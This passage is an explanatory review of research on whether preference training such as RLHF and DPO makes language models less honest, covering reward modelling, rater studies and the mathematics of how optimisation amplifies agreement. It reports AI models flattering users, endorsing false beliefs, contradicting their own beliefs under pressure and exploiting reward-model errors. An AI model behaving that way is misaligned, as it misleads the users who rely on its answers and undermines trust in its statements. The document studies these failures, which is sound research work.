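# Does training on human preferences make language models less honest?

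## How preference training works and what counts as honesty

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as such programs, and their developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. This further training usually includes preference training, in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The model is then trained to make answers like the chosen one more likely. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

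A weakness of preference training is that people choose the answer that seems better, which can be the one that flatters their opinion or sounds confident. Many researchers have concluded that preference training teaches chat models to agree with users' mistakes, and some that it also makes the models overconfident. Testing these conclusions requires knowing what else goes into making a chat model, since preference training is a late and fairly small part of the process. It also requires defining honesty for a machine.

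### From raw text to chat model

Most companies keep their training data secret. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, is a good example to study because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data, the code and saved copies of the model from every stage. This section follows Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes.

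Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The training program runs through up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web pages, code and academic papers, and at each step it adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it continues texts and does not reliably answer questions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) put mathematical and medical questions to several base models and had to filter out replies in which the model had made up further questions.

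Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the training text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, normally shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. For Olmo 3, it means training on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, heavy on mathematics, code and question-answering, much of it machine-written. About 6% of this text consists of instructions with answers, and another 8% is worked reasoning, so the model is trained on examples of assistant replies well before it is tuned as an assistant. A short phase of training on long documents follows.

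The rest of training is called post-training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT set has 2,152,112 prompts, about 300,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Other models wrote many of the answers, and the team replaced those from older systems with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had itself been through preference training, so Olmo 3 could in principle pick up habits from that training by imitating its answers, which would make it harder to tell which stage of Olmo 3's training caused them.

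Preference training then begins, using 259,922 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For many of these pairs, neither a person nor a model compared the two answers. The team took the preferred answer from a large model (Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters) and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, assuming that the large model writes better. For others, a GPT model graded several answers and the worst became the rejected one. Such methods are common. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance of human and machine judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

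The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to each of 171,950 prompts, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if not, while code has to pass test cases. The rewards are less verifiable for the just under 50,000 prompts that are general chat, where another language model grades each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer. The grading model's preferences therefore still shape the model after the preference training stage has ended.

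The training stages affect different abilities differently. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 65.1 after SFT, 79.6 after preference training and 87.3 after the last stage. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model picks the better of two chat replies, preference training raised the score from 21.8 to 43.3, and the last stage lowered it slightly. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, including obscure ones, the score rose from 16.5 to 20.7 with preference training, then fell to 14.1 after the last stage. A model can evidently end up better at pleasing a judge but worse at recalling facts.

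Other teams order the stages differently. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence first used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies, then merged their parameters and finished with SFT. This model had no preference stage. Two of the smaller models had a brief one, used only to stop them from repeating themselves in loops. If a model trained without a preference stage flatters its users, the cause must be another stage or the models that supplied its training examples.

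### From pairs of answers to a reward

RLHF in its original form puts a second model between the raters and the chat model. Raters read two answers and mark which they prefer, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce these ratings to a simple choice of A or B. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. Raters only have to prefer it to the other answer, and both may be wrong.

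Suppose a user writes, "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?" The capital is Canberra. Answer A corrects the user and answer B agrees. A reward model is a model that gives each answer a score, r, predicting how much raters would like it, and developers fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

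The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the correction scores 2 and the agreeing answer scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would pick the correction. To fit the model, developers start with the raters' choices and adjust the scores until the predicted probabilities match those choices as closely as possible. If 73 raters in 100 chose the correction, the difference settles near 1. If 73 had chosen the agreeing answer instead, the difference would settle near −1 and "Yes, Sydney" would get the higher reward despite being false, because the formula has no term for accuracy.

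The formula also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. *Lecture 8*, from the same textbook's website, lists the ways this assumption fails: preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular on complex material (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and mix several qualities into one number. A rater who values both accuracy and courtesy has to weigh one against the other in every choice, and the score records only the outcome.

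Once the reward model is trained, the chat model writes answers and the reward model scores them. Training then shifts the chat model towards answers that score highly, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The optimisation pressure, written β, is the strength of the reward relative to that penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was used to train Olmo 3, adjusts the chat model directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. DPO makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so a bias in the preference pairs can still reach the model.

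Ettinger and colleagues found a mild case of this slant. In their unfiltered pairs, the preferred answer tended to be longer, and in a fifth of the pairs graded by GPT it was longer by 538 tokens or more. Models trained on pairs like these learn to write needlessly long answers, although nobody asked for length itself. The team limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat data. Agreement with a user's false belief is much harder to find in a quarter of a million pairs than a difference in length, which is easy to count.

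### Four properties, one question

The user's remark about Sydney can go wrong in several ways, and the research literature often runs them together.

Truthfulness depends on whether a statement matches the world, regardless of who or what produces it. An honest model says what its internal evidence supports, even where that evidence is mistaken. *Truthful AI* (2021), which set much of the vocabulary, defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but neither property alone guarantees truthfulness. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides false statements into failures of capability and failures of honesty, which call for different fixes.

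*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models contradict their own beliefs. The researchers ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, with extra indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and if the answers agree, they treat that answer as the model's belief. They then ask again in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something false, and count a lie if the new answer contradicts the belief. Of the 30 leading models they tested in early 2025, none was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across a set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). These results show that knowing more does not make a model more honest, but the prompts were built to tempt models into lying, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversation.

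Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the facts, or sound judgement, call for correction. It overlaps with dishonesty without being the same thing, as the possible exchanges about Australia show:

| User's claim | Model's answer to a neutral question | Reply to the user | Truthful? | Honest? | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Canberra | "No, Canberra" | Yes | Yes | No |
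| Sydney | Canberra | "Yes, Sydney" | No | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | "Yes, Sydney" | No | Yes | Yes, if one counts only agreement |
| Canberra | Sydney | "Yes, Canberra" | Yes | No | No, since the user is right |

In the third row, the model is wrong but honest, and the user's remark made no difference to its answer. Studies differ on whether to count this as sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures how often a model endorses a user's false belief, whatever it would have said otherwise. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the model first answers a multiple-choice question before seeing the user's preference, and is sycophantic if it then abandons that answer for the one the user prefers. Only the stricter kind of measurement is direct evidence of dishonesty.

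A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration can only be judged across many answers. If a model names a hundred capitals, says it is 90% sure of each, and gets sixty right, it is badly calibrated on capitals, even if it correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia. Researchers summarise such mismatches as a calibration error.

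Sycophancy and bad calibration may also be connected. When a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney, a model might agree while still representing Canberra internally as the answer, or the user's insistence might shift the model's own estimate towards Sydney. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the idea that a shift in the estimate should show up in the model's confidence scores. Such a shift would also make it harder to call the reply dishonest, because the reply would match the model's estimate at that point.

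Not everyone accepts honesty as the right target. *Truthful AI* prefers truthfulness as a public standard because outsiders can check statements against the world but cannot easily inspect a machine's beliefs. This is a good argument about regulation but a weaker one about training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that rewarding true answers need not produce an honest system, whereas even a system with limited knowledge can be honest. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) raises a different concern, that norms of honesty depend on social roles and the role of an AI system is not yet settled. This matters little for factual questions like the one about Sydney, but it matters more when a user asks for an opinion of their poem.

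### The hypothesis and the proposed remedies

The common account of how preference training damages honesty is a chain with four links:

1. Raters, human or machine, favour answers that agree with the user or sound confident, even when those answers are wrong.
2. The reward model, or DPO working directly on the pairs, learns to favour them too.
3. Optimisation amplifies that learned preference, so the chat model produces such answers more often than it did before.
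4. The model ends up saying things that its own internal evidence does not support, or saying them with more confidence than that evidence warrants.

Each link can fail on its own. Raters might on balance prefer to be corrected, or the chat model might already be as agreeable as it will get before preference training starts. Shapira and colleagues note that earlier evidence for the amplifying step was mostly observational and did not separate the reward from the optimisation. Yang and colleagues go further, criticising researchers for repeating the whole account while rarely testing it against the earlier stages of training. The fourth link gets the least attention, because a rise in agreement is much easier to measure than a gap between what a model says and what its evidence supports.

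Two remedies reflect different views of where the problem starts. One is to correct the reward. For example, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that lowers the score of answers endorsing a user's false belief by just enough to keep sycophancy from rising. The other is to teach honesty before post-training, for instance by mixing machine-written documents about honest assistants into the midtraining text, in the hope that later rewards will not undo it.

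## What raters prefer: agreement against correction

The common account starts with the claim that people, given the choice, pick answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Much of the case for this claim rests on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It showed that five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta deferred to their users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers then examined that feedback.

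### What predicts a rater's choice

They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. For 15,000 of these pairs, GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, politeness, concision and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each quality got a value φ: +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a weight α for every quality:

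P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and each weight measures how much one quality affects raters' choices when the other 22 are equal. The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset correctly predicted about 72%, so the formula with 23 qualities predicts raters' choices about as well as a far larger model.

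Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. The effects were small. No single quality changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, so they would choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one at most about 56 times in 100. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

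This does not establish that raters prefer agreement to truth, because the weight on agreement describes choices between equally truthful answers, whereas the Sydney example sets an agreeable answer against a true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreement has a weight of 0.24 and truthfulness a weight of 0.16. Raters would then choose the false but agreeable answer with probability σ(0.24 − 0.16), or about 52%. If the weights were swapped, they would choose the correction equally often. A correction that is better written or better supported could win with either set of weights.

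Sharma and colleagues therefore also compared agreement with correction directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A language model instructed to agree wrote 4,096 replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared this reply with either a correction alone or a correction with an explanation.

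The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. That is weak evidence of a preference for agreement itself, because the bare correction gave no detail and the sycophantic answer was the best of thousands of drafts. The reward model usually scored corrections with explanations above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. This comparison was also uneven, since only the sycophantic answers had been selected from many drafts. The researchers wanted to know how raters would cope with a capable and persuasive sycophantic model, which is a harder test than most real comparisons.

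Five crowdworkers judged each pair of responses without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A misconception counted as hard if Claude 2 had rated it as likely to be true. The hardest group includes the claims that learning music boosts your thinking and that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking. The researchers concede that some of their misconceptions may be true, so a crowdworker who sides with the user about music lessons is not clearly favoring flattery.

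### When agreement is the right answer

If a user writes, "Canberra is the capital of Australia, right?", the best reply is yes. Raters who choose it are rewarding accuracy, and a dataset full of such exchanges will show a harmless preference for agreement. Researchers can tell how much of the preference is harmless only if they know whether each user was right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues attempted this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an audit published by Meta in October 2026. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three human preference datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 answers, the model's verdicts on whether the agreement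 was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

The study's main measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF these shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a margin of +10.6 percentage points. In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
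|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +14.7% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using an open website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +19.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | +3.3% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. In the other comparisons, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the 56% ceiling in the earlier regression, so the two studies broadly agree on the size of the overall preference.

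The studies interpret the preference for agreement differently. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the margin in favour of agreement was much larger on valid factual claims than on invalid moral ones. Raters may therefore have favoured agreement partly because some users were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

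That conclusion looks sound for Community Alignment. Its annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, and the margin was −7.7% for unsupported claims that users made about themselves. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, because its +23.4% margin on invalid moral and interpersonal claims is the largest in the table and its raters are ordinary users voting for the answer they like. A company that trained on votes like these would reward agreement most strongly where correction was needed.

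There are reasons not to rely too heavily on that one number. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models, so the winner may be better in other ways as well as more agreeable. Unlike the regression, the margin does not control for those other qualities. The audit reports any category with more than 100 cases, so some of its estimates may rest on few votes. Other patterns also changed direction between datasets. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. The choice of raters and the instructions they receive seem to matter as much as any general human preference for agreement.

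Raters' preference for agreement is harmless when the user's claim is valid, but training on that preference may not be. A reward model trained mostly on examples where the user is right could learn to reward agreement itself, since agreeing is also accurate in those examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest balancing valid and invalid claims in the data before training. The audit measures only the raters' choices, so it cannot show how often reward models learn to reward agreement itself.

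### Advice and flattery

Many questions people ask chatbots have no reference answer to check against. For requests for personal advice, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader concept called social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image too much. An answer can do this by validating the user's feelings, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, or accepting a doubtful premise in the question.

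For 1,445 advice queries from three preference datasets, about 38% of preferred answers validated the user emotionally, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. The differences were also small in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, where 5% of preferred answers and 4% of rejected ones validated the user, and 47% and 41% were indirect. Preferred answers were no more likely than rejected ones to accept the user's framing in either sample.

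This is evidence that raters like warmth and tact. It is weaker evidence that they like dishonesty, because a statement like "It's understandable that you feel upset" may well be true. Raters showed no detectable preference for answers that accepted a flawed premise, the habit closest to endorsing a mistake. The gaps in preference are also much smaller than the difference in behaviour they might explain. On a separate set of advice questions, language models validated the user in 72% of answers and people did so in 22%. Training would have to magnify a five-point preference a great deal to produce that fifty-point difference, or else the models must have picked up the habit somewhere else.

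Experiments on users found a clearer preference for flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two, participants imagined being a person whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns.

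Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were more convinced afterward that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "honest", which suggests that many did not notice the flattery and so could not have marked it down.

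These ratings differ from the choices used in preference training because each participant saw only one kind of reply and never chose between two. The replies either endorsed or disapproved, with no neutral reply for comparison, so the experiments cannot show whether participants liked praise or disliked criticism. In the live chats, only one party told the story, and some participants may have been in the right. The forum disputes still come close to testing whether people prefer agreement when they are wrong. Other people had judged the user to be wrong, and participants put in the user's place rated the reply higher when it took their side.

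### How firm the judgements are

All of this assumes that a rater's choice reflects a settled preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested that assumption in a choice-blindness experiment. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an account of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer, but when shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

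The trick tests whether people notice a swap when they can no longer see both answers, and a rater could miss the swap but still make the same choice the next day. Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign of instability. With agreement that close to chance, a single quality that moves choices by six points is not trivial.

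But unstable choices do not by themselves favour agreement. In the earlier example, 73 raters in 100 preferred the correction about Canberra, which gave it a reward advantage of about 1. If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, they would still favour the correction about 64 times in 100, and its advantage would shrink to about 0.57. Wu saw this kind of weakening in trained reward models. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average reward difference in a small model, and it took 33% to halve it in a larger one. The usual accuracy check barely showed the damage when few labels were flipped. Flipping 10% lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

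Noise in the ratings can produce sycophancy only if the errors mostly favor agreement. They could if raters who are unsure of the facts choose by tone. Errors also do the most harm when the two responses have similar rewards. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences, the signal nearly vanished, but flipping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact.

When thirteen language models acting as raters were explicitly pressured to reverse a choice, the median model did so 91% of the time. Nobody argues with a grading model during ordinary training, so this result shows that the models are susceptible to pressure but doesn't measure bias in the labels.

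### Support or shared error

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a mistake. A rater may want to support the user, and so choose the kinder answer while knowing that it is wrong. Or the rater may share the mistake. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will pick "Yes, Sydney" because they think it is correct.

The small preference for validation in advice data fits the first reason. The misconception experiment fits the second better, because its raters had no stake in the user's belief and made mistakes more often on claims that sounded plausible. Some may have had no opinion until they read a confident, well-written answer and adopted its view. The two reasons also need different remedies, since letting raters look things up should help those who share the user's mistake but will do little about those who already know the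 right answer and want to be nice.

Based on the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and chat models when people rate answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do. Someone who writes a mistaken prompt usually believes the mistake, while a stranger may not. If shared error matters much, bias should therefore be worst when the prompt's writer also rates the answers.

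They did not test the conjecture, and neither did any other study described here. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, has the largest margin on invalid moral claims. But its margin on contested factual claims is smaller than that of HH-RLHF (+7.8% against +9.8%), and the datasets differ in many ways besides who wrote the prompts. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts are, if anything, evidence against the conjecture. Endorsement raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale when people discussed their own conflict, and by 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined someone else's. But those experiments also differed in format (a live chat against a single written reply), so the comparison is only suggestive.

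A proper test would first ask authors and strangers what they believe, then have them rate the same pairs of answers. Authors might show a stronger bias toward agreement because they enjoy being supported or because they believe the mistaken claim. To separate these explanations, the test would need to include some strangers who share the author's mistake.

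## How optimising a reward amplifies agreement

Raters' preference for agreement is mostly small, so it can explain a markedly sycophantic chat model only if training amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens, first by calculating how a model trained on a given reward will behave, then by tracing the reward back to the raters' comparisons.

### What training does to the odds

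RLHF balances reward against closeness to the starting model. For each prompt x, developers look for the answer probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π_base is the model before this training. Despite the label, it has normally been through SFT already. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of log(π/π_base) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. A large β means a small penalty for moving away from π_base.

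The solution takes a few lines of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. At the best set of probabilities, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires r(x,y) − (1/β) · log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y))

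Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Now suppose that the user has made a false claim and that every answer either agrees or corrects. Let p be the probability that the starting model agrees. Adding up the new probabilities gives p · m1 for the agreeing answers and (1 − p) · m0 for the corrections, before rescaling. The term m1 is the average of exp(β · r) over the agreeing answers, weighted by how often the starting model writes each one, and m0 is the same average over the corrections. Dividing one total by the other removes the rescaling constant:

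odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × m1/m0

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time with the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so the odds of agreement are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If every agreeing answer scores exactly 1 point more than every correction, the ratio m1/m0 is e^β. At β = 1, the odds rise to 0.43 × 2.72 = 1.17, a probability of about 54%. At β = 2, the probability is 76%. If corrections score 1 point more instead, the probability of agreement falls to about 14% at β = 1.

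| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 1, with corrections scoring 1 point more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% | 14% |
| 80% | 92% | 97% | 99.8% | 60% |

Optimisation thus amplifies whichever behaviour the reward favours, whether agreement or correction. If corrections score higher, the same process makes a model more honest.

Amplification also depends on the starting rate of agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user. They conclude that a model confident of the facts is effectively safe from amplification. A low starting rate does help at moderate pressure, which is one reason to try teaching honesty before post-training, but strong pressure still raises agreement from 1% to 60% in the first row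 of the table.

### Average scores and exceptional answers

The result also holds for behaviours other than agreement. Let g(x,y) measure any feature of an answer, such as its length or politeness. Shapira and colleagues prove that

average g after − average g before = Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β · r). Both Z and the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, are taken over the starting model's answers. Nobody has to reward agreement deliberately for it to spread. Agreeing answers only need to score higher among the answers that the model already writes, even if they do so because they are warmer or better written.

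When the pressure is weak, the change in agreement is roughly β · p(1 − p) times the reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. Agreement rises when the gap is positive and falls when it is negative. With p = 30%, a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, it rises by about 2.1 percentage points.

Under stronger optimisation pressure, the difference in average reward can fail to predict whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose that all agreeing answers score 1, while corrections score 0 except for one in twenty that is exceptionally clear and scores 5. Corrections then average 0.25, which is 0.75 less than agreeing answers. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to about 33% at β = 0.2 but falls to 12% at β = 1, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few excellent corrections. Similarly, a few exceptionally flattering answers can increase agreement even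 when corrections score higher on average.

### How comparisons tilt the reward

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create a reward gap. If raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair with probability P, the log-odds of that choice are log(P/(1 − P)). When raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and data are unlimited, the reward gap equals the average of these log-odds across the pairs.

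A slight but consistent bias in the labels can produce a large change in behaviour if developers optimise hard enough. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55 times in 100, the reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. At β = 1, this raises agreement only from 30% to 34%. But β multiplies the reward, so a gap of 0.2 at β = 5 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 1, and agreement reaches 54%. At β = 10, it reaches 76%.

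A few strong preferences can make the reward favour correction even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because near-unanimous verdicts have much larger log-odds than narrow ones. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth adds an absurd justification and wins 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. The audit of preference data by Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted how often the more agreeable answer won, so even a clearly positive margin does not show which way a reward trained on those data would lean.

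Real preferences may also fail to fit Bradley-Terry. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.07. They also prove a limit on how far the reward gap can fall below the average log-odds. If all the probabilities for these pairs, both the raters' and the reward model's, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions are wrong by ε on average, then the reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the amount subtracted is 0.22. The bound would then still guarantee that the reward favours agreement for a bias of 60 to 40, but not for one of 55 to 45.

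### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N optimises the reward more strongly, as a larger β does in training.

A model that agrees with the user in 30% of its drafts will agree more or less often if it returns only the highest-scoring of N drafts. If agreeing answers always outscore corrections, it returns a correction only when all N drafts are corrections. The agreement rate is then 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51% with two drafts, 76% with four and 94% with eight. If corrections always score higher, the rate falls to 9% with two drafts and below 1% with four.

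The change in any behaviour g is N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Only the ranking matters, so a lead of a hundredth of a point counts as much as one of ten points. This formula describes the selection exactly, but training can only approach the ideal described by the odds formula.

The two methods are related but not interchangeable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites proofs that best-of-N asymptotically approaches the exponential solution for bounded rewards under certain regularity conditions. However, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that this is not guaranteed in general for a fixed N. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) accordingly uses exponential reweighting as a separate check on best-of-N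 results. A best-of-N experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of which direction a reward pushes a model, but weaker evidence of how far training would move it.

### Tests on public reward models

To see how often real rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions from public benchmarks and added a user's opinion. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

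The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The share was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer. A count of prompts does not measure the size of the score gaps, so it does not establish whether optimisation would raise or lower sycophancy overall.

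The instructions may have affected the scores too. An answer written to support the user is likely to sound more encouraging and hedge less, and the researchers did not control for length or positive wording. The measured gap is misleading if this tone comes only from the instructions, but if a model's ordinary agreeing answers share it, the tone helps explain how training increases agreement. Also, in one of the prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. Agreeing with that user is not sycophantic, so if those prompts count towards the 30–40%, the figure is somewhat too high.

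The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then applied best-of-N to a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second. The prediction could have failed, because the gaps were measured on answers that another model had been instructed to write. But the test was still fairly easy to pass, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers.

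There is less evidence from actual training. A version of the same 8-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than the SFT version. This fits the common account but is hard to reconcile with the finding that rewards favoured correction on most prompts. The reward gaps might be larger on the prompts where they favour agreement, or the SFT model might already have corrected users so often on the other prompts that it had little room to improve. The reward used in the PPO training may also have differed from the three measured. A comparison of one pair of models is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

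The theory assumes ideal conditions, with unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any answer, and optimisation that reaches the exact best solution. Actual reward models learn from limited data, and a chat model can find answers that exploit their errors. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this could alter the predicted effects. Their formula also solves for each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Rewarding a model for agreeing with a user who says Canberra is Australia's capital might make it more likely to agree with one who says Sydney is, and the formula leaves this out. The formula also describes only the end point of training, not how the model changes along the way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait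 more common during reinforcement learning, but it is not specific to sycophancy.

### When a written rubric supplies the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to human preferences, so they see their analysis as support for methods that replace human raters with explicit rules or oversight by other models. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta gives a reason for caution, because written rules can reward agreement too.

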